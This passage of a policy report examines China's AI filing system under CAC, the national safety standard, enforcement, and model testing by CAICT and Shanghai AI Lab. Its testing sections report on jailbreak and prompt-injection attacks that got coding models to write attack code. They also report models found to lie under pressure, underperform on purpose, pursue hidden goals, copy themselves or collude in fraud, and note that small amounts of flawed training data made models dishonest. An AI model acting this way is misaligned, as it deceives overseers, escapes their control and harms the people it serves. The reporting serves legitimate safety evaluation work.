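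The numbers in GB/T 45654-2025 support this criticism. Political risks get the most keywords. Political risks and discrimination also have the highest minimum number of questions, and they are the only categories with a refusal test. Sheehan and Singer, who are more optimistic about China's interest in frontier risks, agree that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for its binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change.

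There is also good evidence that official concern has widened. AI Safety in China found that the first framework already covered frontier risks substantially, and each later version has added more. In May 2026, CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a risk and reserve final decisions for the user. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies this speech as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

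It is less clear how deep the concern goes. DigiChina's contributors doubt that China's leaders mean the same thing as foreign researchers who worry about a model developing goals of its own. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that deals mainly with practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

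The two sides of this dispute mostly cite different documents. Those who see a broad approach to safety in China cite frameworks, speeches and research reports, while those who see mainly content control cite the test that developers use when they seek approval. The test matters more for judging a particular model. A Chinese developer can meet every threshold in GB/T 45654-2025 without asking its model a single question about building a weapon or testing whether it resists shutdown.

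## What the filing record shows

Developers use the national standard's tests mainly to pass filing, CAC's pre-launch review. CAC and six other agencies created the duty to file through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which they issued that July and which took effect on 15 August. During filing, officials see documents and test results that few others outside the company see. The public gets a list of the services that passed, which had 1,245 entries by 31 October 2026.

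### From application to public listing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for any generative service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including image generators and programming interfaces (APIs) open to users. A Hangzhou company that has trained its own language model would therefore need a filing to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

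The company usually starts with algorithm filing, an older procedure. CAC introduced it in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which decide what a user sees next. The company fills in forms online and attaches a self-assessment. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes this stage as relatively easy and largely a formality.

The company then completes the harder procedure, which lawyers call large-model filing, with CAC's office in its home province, Zhejiang. It submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that sells help with filing, also lists the model's architecture, its training methods and proof of where the data came from, such as licences and contracts.

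Provincial officials also test the chatbot themselves, using accounts the company provides. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Sabio names a mismatch between the paperwork and the product as a common reason for delay, for instance when the self-assessment describes a safety control that is missing or doesn't work. If that is right, some officials check what companies tell them.

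CAC has not said what its officials test. The industry insiders Bit Wise interviewed all agreed that content security comes first, which is consistent with the national standard's emphasis on political content.

Once the national CAC completes the filing, the chatbot receives a number and joins the public list. The company must show the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page, as Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) explains. In Beijing, the whole process took two months on average by February 2026, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). City officials credited a scheme offering applicants one-on-one guidance.

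### Three procedures with similar names

A company whose app only calls somebody else's filed model can register with the local CAC office, which is a lighter procedure than filing. According to Sabio, which procedure applies depends on control of the model. Writing prompts for a filed model may only need registration, but changing the model's weights or running a copy independently requires full filing.

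| Procedure | Who completes it | How officials review it | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation, search, generative and other algorithms | Online check of forms and a self-assessment | 5,822 (November 2025) |
| Generative AI filing | Public services running their own model | Documents, test accounts and repeated testing | 1,245 (October 2026) |
| Registration | Apps that directly call a filed model | Lighter local procedure | 955 (October 2026) |

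A chatbot with its own model needs both algorithm filing and generative AI filing. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng et al., 2026) calls this the "dual filing" requirement.

The overlap makes it easy to overstate how many models officials have tested. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative AI tools on CAC's lists in April 2025, but 3,234 of them came from the older algorithm registry. The other 505 probably included registrations as well as filings, since CAC had announced only 346 filings by the end of March. Using the total as the number of models that had passed a thorough review would therefore overstate that number by a factor of about ten.

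### The counts since 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had filed 64 generative AI services by December 2023, according to Cui (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filings and 105 registrations for the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. Filings reached 988 by 30 June 2026, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and another 124 followed in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), covers September and October and is dated 20 November.

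| Date | Total filed | Newly filed | Total registered | Newly registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | | | |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 238 | 105 | |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 | 330 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 240 | 598 | 163 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

The pace of filings has more than tripled, from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 66 a month in September and October 2026. It also rose within 2026, from 48 new filings in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) to 72 in March and April (Digital Policy Alert).

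CAC may have hired more reviewers, applicants may have become better at preparing, or the review may have become lighter. Two statements from 2024 give some reason to suspect a lighter review. A lawyer told Bit Wise that CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. In August, CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' compliance costs. But neither statement shows that CAC lowered its standards, and Bit Wise found no official details of a change.

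Since 2023, each total has equalled the previous total plus the new filings. Article 17 allows for cancelling a filing, and in a market this crowded some services have presumably closed. Either none of them cancelled their filings, or CAC doesn't subtract cancelled filings from the total. The 1,245 is best read as the number of approvals CAC has ever given, which may be well above the number of services still running.

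### What the public list leaves out

Trivium China collected everything that CAC had released about each entry. Each record lists a number, an approval date, the names of the tool and its developer, and the province. Some also include a very brief description, the app or website that uses the tool, and whether the tool is for businesses or consumers.

The entries don't include the developer's test scores, the test questions, the officials' findings or the changes they asked for. Pi and colleagues describe a similar gap in the older registry, where companies submit extensive technical data but the public gets a short summary. CAC releases the entries in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search them has to compile a database first.

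There are legitimate reasons to keep part of this secret. A published list of blocked keywords would help people evade the filter, and a company could train its model on published test questions. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also forbids officials and assessors to leak commercial secrets. But none of these reasons prevents CAC from publishing a score for each group of risks, or the number of applications it has sent back.

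It is also hard to tell which version of a model officials reviewed. Pi and colleagues point out that DeepSeek first appeared in the older registry in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were on the list. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that. Perhaps most updates don't count as changes, or companies don't report them, or the notices omit them.

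The list has gaps, but it is still useful. Trivium China thought it remarkable that anyone could obtain a nearly complete inventory of a country's public generative AI tools, something the United States doesn't have. It used the inventory to estimate that organisations with ties to the state had registered about 22 percent of the tools, so officials often review products from state-linked organisations. Users can also look up whether a chatbot has a filing number and which company is responsible for it.

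### Why a list of passes can't show strictness

The published list includes only approved services, so it does not show what share of applicants passed. The 133 approvals of September and October 2026 would represent a pass rate of 95 percent if 140 services had applied, but 10 percent if 1,330 had.

According to Bit Wise, the tech news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent of them had completed filing. That leaves nearly 170 that had not, but not all of them had tried and failed. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Other developers may have been waiting for an answer or still preparing an application.

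Even an exact pass rate would be hard to interpret, because companies can try again. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that companies can't really fail, because those that don't pass adjust their models and go back, although some may have to keep doing this for a long time. A demanding provincial office that sends every model back five times could end up approving nearly as many companies as a lax one that accepts every model at the first attempt. To distinguish them, an outsider would need to know how many rounds each model went through, what officials objected to and which companies gave up.

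Companies also decide whether to apply. If developers knew the review was severe, those with weak models would fix them first or stay away, and officials would reject few applications. Officials would also reject few if they approved any application with the required attachments.

### What the lawyers said

The best account of how the review works in practice comes from interviews Bit Wise held between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. At the time, CAC had filed fewer than 200 services.

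The lawyers and Bit Wise's other sources disagreed on basic points. Some reported that companies start the large-model filing themselves, while others said CAC requests it after the algorithm filing. Some thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought those offices passed the documents to the national CAC. Some lawyers reported that CAC had outsourced testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Bit Wise suggests that practice may differ between provinces, and notes that the procedures kept changing.

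These contradictions matter for credibility because two filing numbers that look the same represent different amounts of checking if one province tests a model for weeks and another forwards the paperwork. The interviews don't establish how common either practice was, let alone how common it is now. Lawyers who advise applicants also have a professional reason to describe the process as difficult, although they know it much better than most outsiders.

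Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that officials treated registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Zhang's description fits the legal text better, since Article 17 refers companies to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after starting the service. But in the interviews, the lawyers described officials testing models before launch, which supports Sheehan's account. Pi and colleagues also classify the system as pre-market approval, though they found no explicit legal basis for its offline consultations and testing.

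### The Chinese and British registers

Pi and colleagues compared China's system with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They studied the rules, guidance and published entries of both.

The British register covers public bodies, while the Chinese one mainly covers companies. A British department fills in a standard template describing its tool's purpose, design, data, risks and any impact assessments, and the record goes into a searchable public database. Nobody outside the department verifies the record, and a department can use a tool without having published one. The database held only about 80 records by 2025, although the scheme became mandatory for central government in February 2024.

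One British record shows the weakness of disclosure without review. In 2022 two police forces published an entry for a tool that would help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The entry listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 the entry still didn't have one, and Pi and colleagues learned only from another source that the police had put the tool on hold.

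Outsiders could still notice the missing assessment because the police had published their promise. Amnesty International UK used information from the register in an investigation of police algorithms. A Chinese campaigner would have to obtain a company's self-assessment before they could find an equivalent omission in it.

Chinese officials can demand evidence and keep a product off the market, which no one running the British register can do. It is less clear whether they have the time and skill to check what they receive. Pi and colleagues could not observe how Chinese officials verify technical submissions and doubted that officials could verify all the submissions. The comparison has limits, because a company has trade secrets to protect in a way that a police force mostly doesn't.

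### Systems that escape filing

Developers have to file only if they offer a service to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and let its own engineers use it without filing. The exemption is sensible for rules about public content, but it leaves a large gap for loss of control, because a model that writes code or runs experiments inside a company could cause trouble before the public uses it.

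A Chinese company that serves only foreign customers also falls outside the Measures, and Bit Wise suggests that some developers might launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. It is less clear whether business software is exempt. Insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes asked companies to file products meant only for enterprise customers. A foreign company that wants to reach the Chinese public is not exempt, and Article 20 allows CAC to ask other agencies to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

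The Interim Measures don't mention the release of model weights. On a plain reading, a developer that puts weights online for download is publishing software, not running a service that generates content for the public. However, Article 22 counts as providers those who offer services through APIs "and other means", so an official might try to apply it to developers who release weights. The duty to file clearly begins when someone in China runs the downloaded model as a public service. According to Sabio, that operator must complete a full filing even if it hasn't changed the weights.

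Filing is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. The developer may have filed a chatbot based on the same model, but the public entry doesn't identify the weights. Officials tested that chatbot through accounts the company set up, quite possibly with the chatbot's guardrails in place. The national standard also requires the developer to test the model's direct output, but that test is in the filing, not in the public entry.

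### Enforcement

Under Article 21, officials can warn or publicly criticise a provider that breaks the rules, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also impose penalties under other laws.

In September 2026 CAC published ten recent enforcement cases, and the state news agency, 新华社, carried them. Two concerned AI services that had skipped the required security assessment. A company in Sichuan had offered AI chat and image generation in a mini-program on the messaging app WeChat and had not labelled the results as AI-generated. Officials ordered the mini-program offline. A company in Jiangsu had run two websites that relayed users' questions to several large models. Officials warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem and deal strictly with the staff responsible.

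CAC named neither company. Officials fined neither, although they fined the companies in six of the other eight cases for failures such as leaving a weak administrator password in place. Both services appear to have been intermediaries offering access to AI. These two cases show that officials look for unassessed services, but they are not evidence that officials catch dangerous behaviour in a leading developer's model, because the offence in each was a missing assessment or label.

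CAC's campaign against abuses of AI, which began in April 2026, was much larger. Its targets included failure to complete filing or registration, inadequate content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. In the first phase officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to an official account on Xinhua's website. They also removed nine open-source datasets. The account doesn't break down the 14,000 by offence, so it is impossible to tell how many involved a failure to file.

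The campaign did make filing harder to avoid. Huawei added a check of filing status to its app store's review, so an unfiled app may lose its customers before an official notices it. Officials in Zhejiang told companies to improve their models' screening and retest the models frequently. According to the account, MiniMax, a large developer, also blocked people who tried to use AI to write viruses and phishing software. This is one of the few signs of attention to a frontier risk in the enforcement record, but the account describes a company's own efforts and includes no test of how well they work.

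### Does the power to stop a launch make the assurance better?

There is a good argument that filing offers more assurance than a voluntary scheme. A company that volunteers its test results can choose which tests to run and leave out the failures. In China, every company that wants to offer its own model to the public must go through the review, including those with the most to hide. Officials can try the product before its release and make the company wait. Even a month's delay is expensive for a start-up whose rivals launch every week, so it has a strong reason to fix whatever officials object to. This could make models safer even if officials never formally rejected one.

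The argument works only for the harms that officials look for. They have every reason to look for political content, since an embarrassing answer from an approved chatbot would reflect badly on the agency that approved it. They have the keywords and test questions they need, and they can recognise a bad answer. A filing number is therefore fair evidence that a service rarely produces openly subversive text in response to ordinary questions. It provides little evidence about the risks of weapons or loss of control, which the standard leaves out. Officials could use their test accounts to ask about nerve agents, but there is no public evidence that they do.

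Officials also have reasons to approve filings. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) celebrates the city's more than 200 filed large models, 30 percent of the national total. Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan (about 140,000 US dollars) for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. A provincial reviewer who delays a leading local company's model may be protecting the public, but is also keeping down a count that the local government wants to raise. The national CAC's involvement should reduce this pressure, though by how much depends on whether it retests the models or relies on the province's work.

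For a frontier risk, then, a voluntary test that a company has published in detail can be better evidence than a compulsory review whose contents are secret. The company may have chosen a flattering test, but other researchers can criticise its method and, if the weights are open, try to repeat the test. CAC could give its own review some of this credibility, without revealing any test questions, by announcing even once that it had held back a well-known model because of a dangerous capability and describing what the developer had to change.

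## What state-affiliated institutes test and publish

CAC does not publish the findings of its pre-launch review, but several state-affiliated institutes test Chinese models and publish at least some of their results. Some of these results reflect poorly on leading companies, and some concern dangers missing from the national standard, such as models helping with cyberattacks or copying themselves. The two most prominent testers are Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, the think tank under MIIT.

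### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models, in April 2024. It runs the benchmark through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which helps recruit companies. More than 30 organisations take part, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report on AI safety governance. The test data contain over a million items in about 30 categories, grouped under legal red lines, data security and social ethics. Testers also try to get around each model's safety training. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report on the AI industry, reports more than 80 templates for such attacks.

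The first tests covered some unusual subjects, including a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes in *Abandoned?*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. CAICT then released results every quarter. At the end of 2024 it attacked seven language models and nine models that also handle images, using methods such as prompt injection, in which someone inserts hostile instructions into the text a model reads. The May 2025 update covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A later CAICT report gave hallucination rates for 15 models, all above 10 percent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

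CAICT did not say in its quarterly updates which company's model received each score. A reader could learn that Chinese models were weak against a certain attack, but could not tell which model to avoid.

CAICT concedes in its governance report that the industry has no authoritative, unified system of safety tests and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. In its industry report, CAICT adds that some developers cheat on public leaderboards and that methods for detecting whether a model has trained on the test questions are immature.

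### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT's most informative published test, in July 2025, assessed 15 open-source models that write code: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.AI. The test set had more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT built the items from fragments of real open-source projects and used 13 attack methods to turn them into malicious requests.

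The models wrote code from descriptions, rewrote existing code and explained code in words. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware.

Writing code from a description produced the worst results. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When the testers used more advanced attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. The models resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code maliciously. They also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT thought code explanation was harder to misuse.

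CAICT gave each model one of four risk grades, rating one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The industry report explains that such grades reflect how much a model hallucinates in a particular use and how much actual harm could follow. It does not explain how CAICT weighs faulty code against malware, or what score separates a medium risk from a high one, so the grades rank the models without showing how far apart they are.

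CAICT named the three developers but anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Eleven models received a medium or high grade. DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models in the test between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been among the eleven. A bank choosing between two of Alibaba's Qwen models would need to know which models received those grades, but the anonymised results don't show this.

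The test included no foreign models, so it can't show whether Chinese coding models are riskier than American ones. It also left out closed models, which may have stronger or weaker protections. The test is still good evidence that in mid-2025 several leading Chinese developers were releasing coding models that would readily help an amateur attacker. CAICT's parent ministry wants these companies to succeed, so CAICT had little to gain from exaggerating their faults.

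### DeepSeek R1 and inducement attacks

CAICT also tested the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 with Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of steps before it answers. The testers found that 6 percent of these chains involved sensitive categories of content, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". A filter that checks only the final answer could miss this content.

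This is a rare case of CAICT publishing an unfavourable figure about a named model. But the finding is mainly about content control, and the figure depends heavily on which questions the testers asked. Ant Group's link to Alibaba, which competes with DeepSeek, is another reason to want to see the questions.

In another test, CAICT found that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often (a 200 percent increase) under "inducement attacks", which try to coax a model into misbehaving. CAICT did not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 20 percent to 60 percent. It also did not name the model, so the model's users and competitors can do little with the result.

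Researchers at Peking University found that a short Chinese prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly, as could strings of garbled characters. This flaw is less serious than helping with malware, but the finding is more useful because ChinAI printed the prompt and anyone with a copy of R1 could try it.

CAICT's tests cover frontier risks unevenly. Its November 2025 safety report covered cyberattacks but did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China called the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier publicly stressed the importance of these risks. In the same report, CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

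### The 2026 round

In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for a new round of tests in June and July, after which it planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The five groups of tests cover models, development platforms, applications, AI used for security work, and infrastructure. They include safety tests for coding models and AI smartphones, and a test of how much of its coding an AI system does autonomously. It is unclear whether CAICT has published any scores from this round.

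CAICT could test open-source coding models in 2025 without anyone's permission because it could download them. When companies choose whether to register for a test, those that expect to do badly can stay away, so good results are weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Suppose 40 companies have similar products, ten would fail, and those ten don't register. CAICT would then certify 30 companies out of 30, and the public would see the same list as if the whole industry were sound. A buyer could still learn something about a certified company if CAICT published the pass mark and the company's score.

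### Shanghai AI Lab's framework

Shanghai AI Lab has published the most detailed Chinese tests of frontier risks. The tests follow the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the lab wrote with Concordia AI, a private safety group. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 models.

Under the framework, the assessor first considers how a particular harm could come about: where someone would deploy the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities the model would need. For a cyberattack, these might be an AI agent with internet access, a criminal group, and the ability to find and exploit a flaw in a company's server.

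The assessor then compares the model with two thresholds. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it routinely while monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is low enough.

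The lab's thresholds are closer to a safety decision than the national standard's 90 percent pass mark because they treat each danger separately, so a model can't offset dangerous knowledge of chemistry with polite answers about ethnic groups. But the lab set those thresholds itself, with Concordia AI, and has no power to suspend anything.

### The results of July 2025 and February 2026

The first report covered 18 models, none of which crossed a red line. Two were from DeepSeek, six from Alibaba and ten from American and European companies.

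| Risk | What the lab tested | Result in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles and carrying out whole attacks | All models green | Yes |
| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow | Yes |
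| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure and underperforming on purpose | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | All models green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on another machine | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned | No |

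The lab's researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and thought that firmer claims would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen. They also noticed that safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 models released up to the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The team extended its test of autonomous hacking to 32 simulated environments. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, models quickly solved the easy and moderately difficult ones but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They were also poor at correcting their own mistakes.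 Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

Some of the findings on deception and agents may last longer. The team found that training a model on data with 1 to 5 percent flawed examples was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. It also studied agents that change their own behaviour by storing memories and making tools, and found that reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. The best result was a new training method that reduced how far persuasion shifted models' opinions by up to 62.36 percent, without making the models less capable.

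The second report has two gaps that matter for judging Chinese models. It did not update the biological and chemical tests, so the lab's July 2025 warning remains unresolved and concerns models that developers have since replaced several times. It also left out DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer. Liu and colleagues explain how they chose a diverse set of models but not why they dropped DeepSeek. The text introducing the selection still mentions DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Mistral, apparently because the team reused it from the first report, but the list of models includes none of them.

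Shanghai AI Lab also builds models, including the Intern series, but none of them appears on either list. The reason may be innocent, since fewer people use them than use Qwen or DeepSeek, but the lab has still published risk grades for its competitors' models in a report that does not cover its own.

### Why two Chinese tests can disagree

CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab both finished tests of DeepSeek and Alibaba models in July 2025. The lab put every model it tested in the green zone for cyber offence. CAICT graded most of its coding models as medium or high risk, largely because they helped amateurs write attack code.

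Both ratings can be right, because the lab mainly tested whether a model could break into a system, while CAICT tested whether it would comply when someone requested harmful code. A model might write malware for anyone who asks and still be unable to carry out an attack from start to finish. The two institutes also tested different versions of the companies' models and chose their own thresholds, so "green" and "medium" are not on the same scale.

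In its industry report, CAICT cites a team at Fudan University that tested 32 Chinese and foreign models and found that 11 could already copy themselves. This finding and the lab's conclusion that most models were in the green zone can both be true, though Fudan's sounds more alarming. The other 21 models did not show the ability, and a model that copies itself in an easy test may still be below the lab's yellow line.

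A developer could quote whichever result suits it. An outsider who reads that a Chinese institute found a model safe therefore needs to know which institute ran the test, which danger it covered, and whether it measured the model's capabilities or its compliance with requests.

### What CnAISDA does

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not test models itself. They describe it mainly as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. The institutes in Britain and the United States, by contrast, evaluate models from their own countries' companies.

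DigiChina lists eight members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and CCID, a government centre for industrial development.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network and supplies its address and telephone number. Several people behind CnAISDA have warned of catastrophic risks for years, including Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award. CCID is a more surprising member because it has done little work on AI. It belongs to MIIT and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

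Singer and colleagues report that some members do test models, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These institutes test for outputs ranging from content the government thinks harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of this work "sometimes unclear".

CnAISDA has continued to hold meetings. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reports that CnAISDA hosted a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a discussion of evaluation and standards for frontier AI that CnAISDA organised at the 2026 conference. Private meetings can help testers agree on methods, but they give the public no evidence about any model.

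The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a city-level institute directed by the scientist Zeng Yi, is an active tester outside the network. Its researchers and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found widespread weaknesses in frontier models and released their benchmark publicly (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench*).

### A new benchmark and two that lapsed

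In July 2026 another body under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began work on its own safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard testing platform to help companies with compliance. The centre planned to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs.

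The benchmark will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, so the centre has probably adopted the standard's list. That list largely leaves out frontier risks.

The centre invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark. It published the notice on a Monday, with applications due on Tuesday, apparently the next day. Such a short deadline would favour organisations that already knew about the project. When Chen reported on it, the centre was still recruiting partners and had no results to publish.

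When Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025, only CAICT's was still getting regular updates. SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group, launched SuperCLUE-Safety in September 2023 and last added models to it in January 2024, although it updated its other benchmarks about once a week. Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University released Flames, a test of models' values, in November 2023. Its page had not changed since December 2023, and the leaderboard still showed the original results.

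Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word. Developers can run some of these tests themselves, and SuperCLUE had worked on a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. He later corrected his conclusion that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking to little more than hallucination tests, after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed. If a specialist who reads Chinese reports every week can miss CAICT's most important results, most foreign customers will too.

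Scores go out of date quickly because developers replace their models often. Readers can infer almost nothing about a model released in 2026 from a high 2023 score on Flames, and the developer may have included the public questions in its training data since then.

### How independent the testers are

CAICT's weakest point is who controls it. It is under MIIT and has further ties to the industry. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also secretary-general of AIIA, an association of the companies CAICT tests, and CAICT provides AIIA's secretariat. Four people from CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote CAICT's governance report.

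CAICT also has its own reasons to want Chinese companies to do well. In its industry report, it proposes that groups of countries such as BRICS recognise one another's assessments, so that a company could certify an AI product once and sell it in several countries. This would make a Chinese certificate more valuable to exporters and give CAICT a reason to avoid a reputation for failing its best-known customers.

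Shanghai AI Lab depends on government support. Its director, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote the 2026 risk report and chairs TC260's AI safety working group. These roles could help bring tests of frontier risks into the official standards. They also mean that one person helps to build models, assess competitors' models and set the rules for both.

Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise, and it is more independent of the state than the lab is, but it also works with developers. In November 2026, its staff and three people from Z.AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The lab's 2026 tests included a model from Z.AI, listed under the company's older name, Zhipu. Working with a company can improve its practices, but it also makes public criticism of the company harder.

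The institutes' record of publishing bad news counts in their favour. CAICT reported that most of the coding models it tested posed a medium or high risk, and it published an unfavourable figure for DeepSeek's best-known product. The lab warned about biological and chemical risks, though it could have omitted them. These publications show that the authorities do not suppress every unfavourable result.

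State-affiliated institutes usually publish their harshest results about a group of models or a model they don't name. This spares companies embarrassment while letting officials and engineers see the problem. It may also make companies more willing to cooperate, which would produce more findings. But it removes most of the commercial pressure a bad result would create, because customers can't tell which model to avoid.

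The institutes are therefore probably more inclined to leave out tests or results than to invent numbers. Inventing a score for a downloadable model would be risky because a foreign laboratory could test the same model and expose the fabrication. Outsiders can't see which tests an institute chose not to run or which results it chose not to publish. An adverse result from CAICT or the lab therefore deserves considerable trust, while a certificate or a gap in the results deserves much less.

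### Whether an outsider could repeat the tests

Repeating a test requires the same model, the same questions and the same rules for marking the answers.

| Test | Did the institute name the models? | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's coding test | It named the developers but anonymised most results | Roughly, by building similar questions |
| CAICT and Ant Group's test of DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Only with their questions and list of sensitive categories |
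| CAICT's test of inducement attacks | No | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests | Yes, with exact versions | In large part, for the open-source models |
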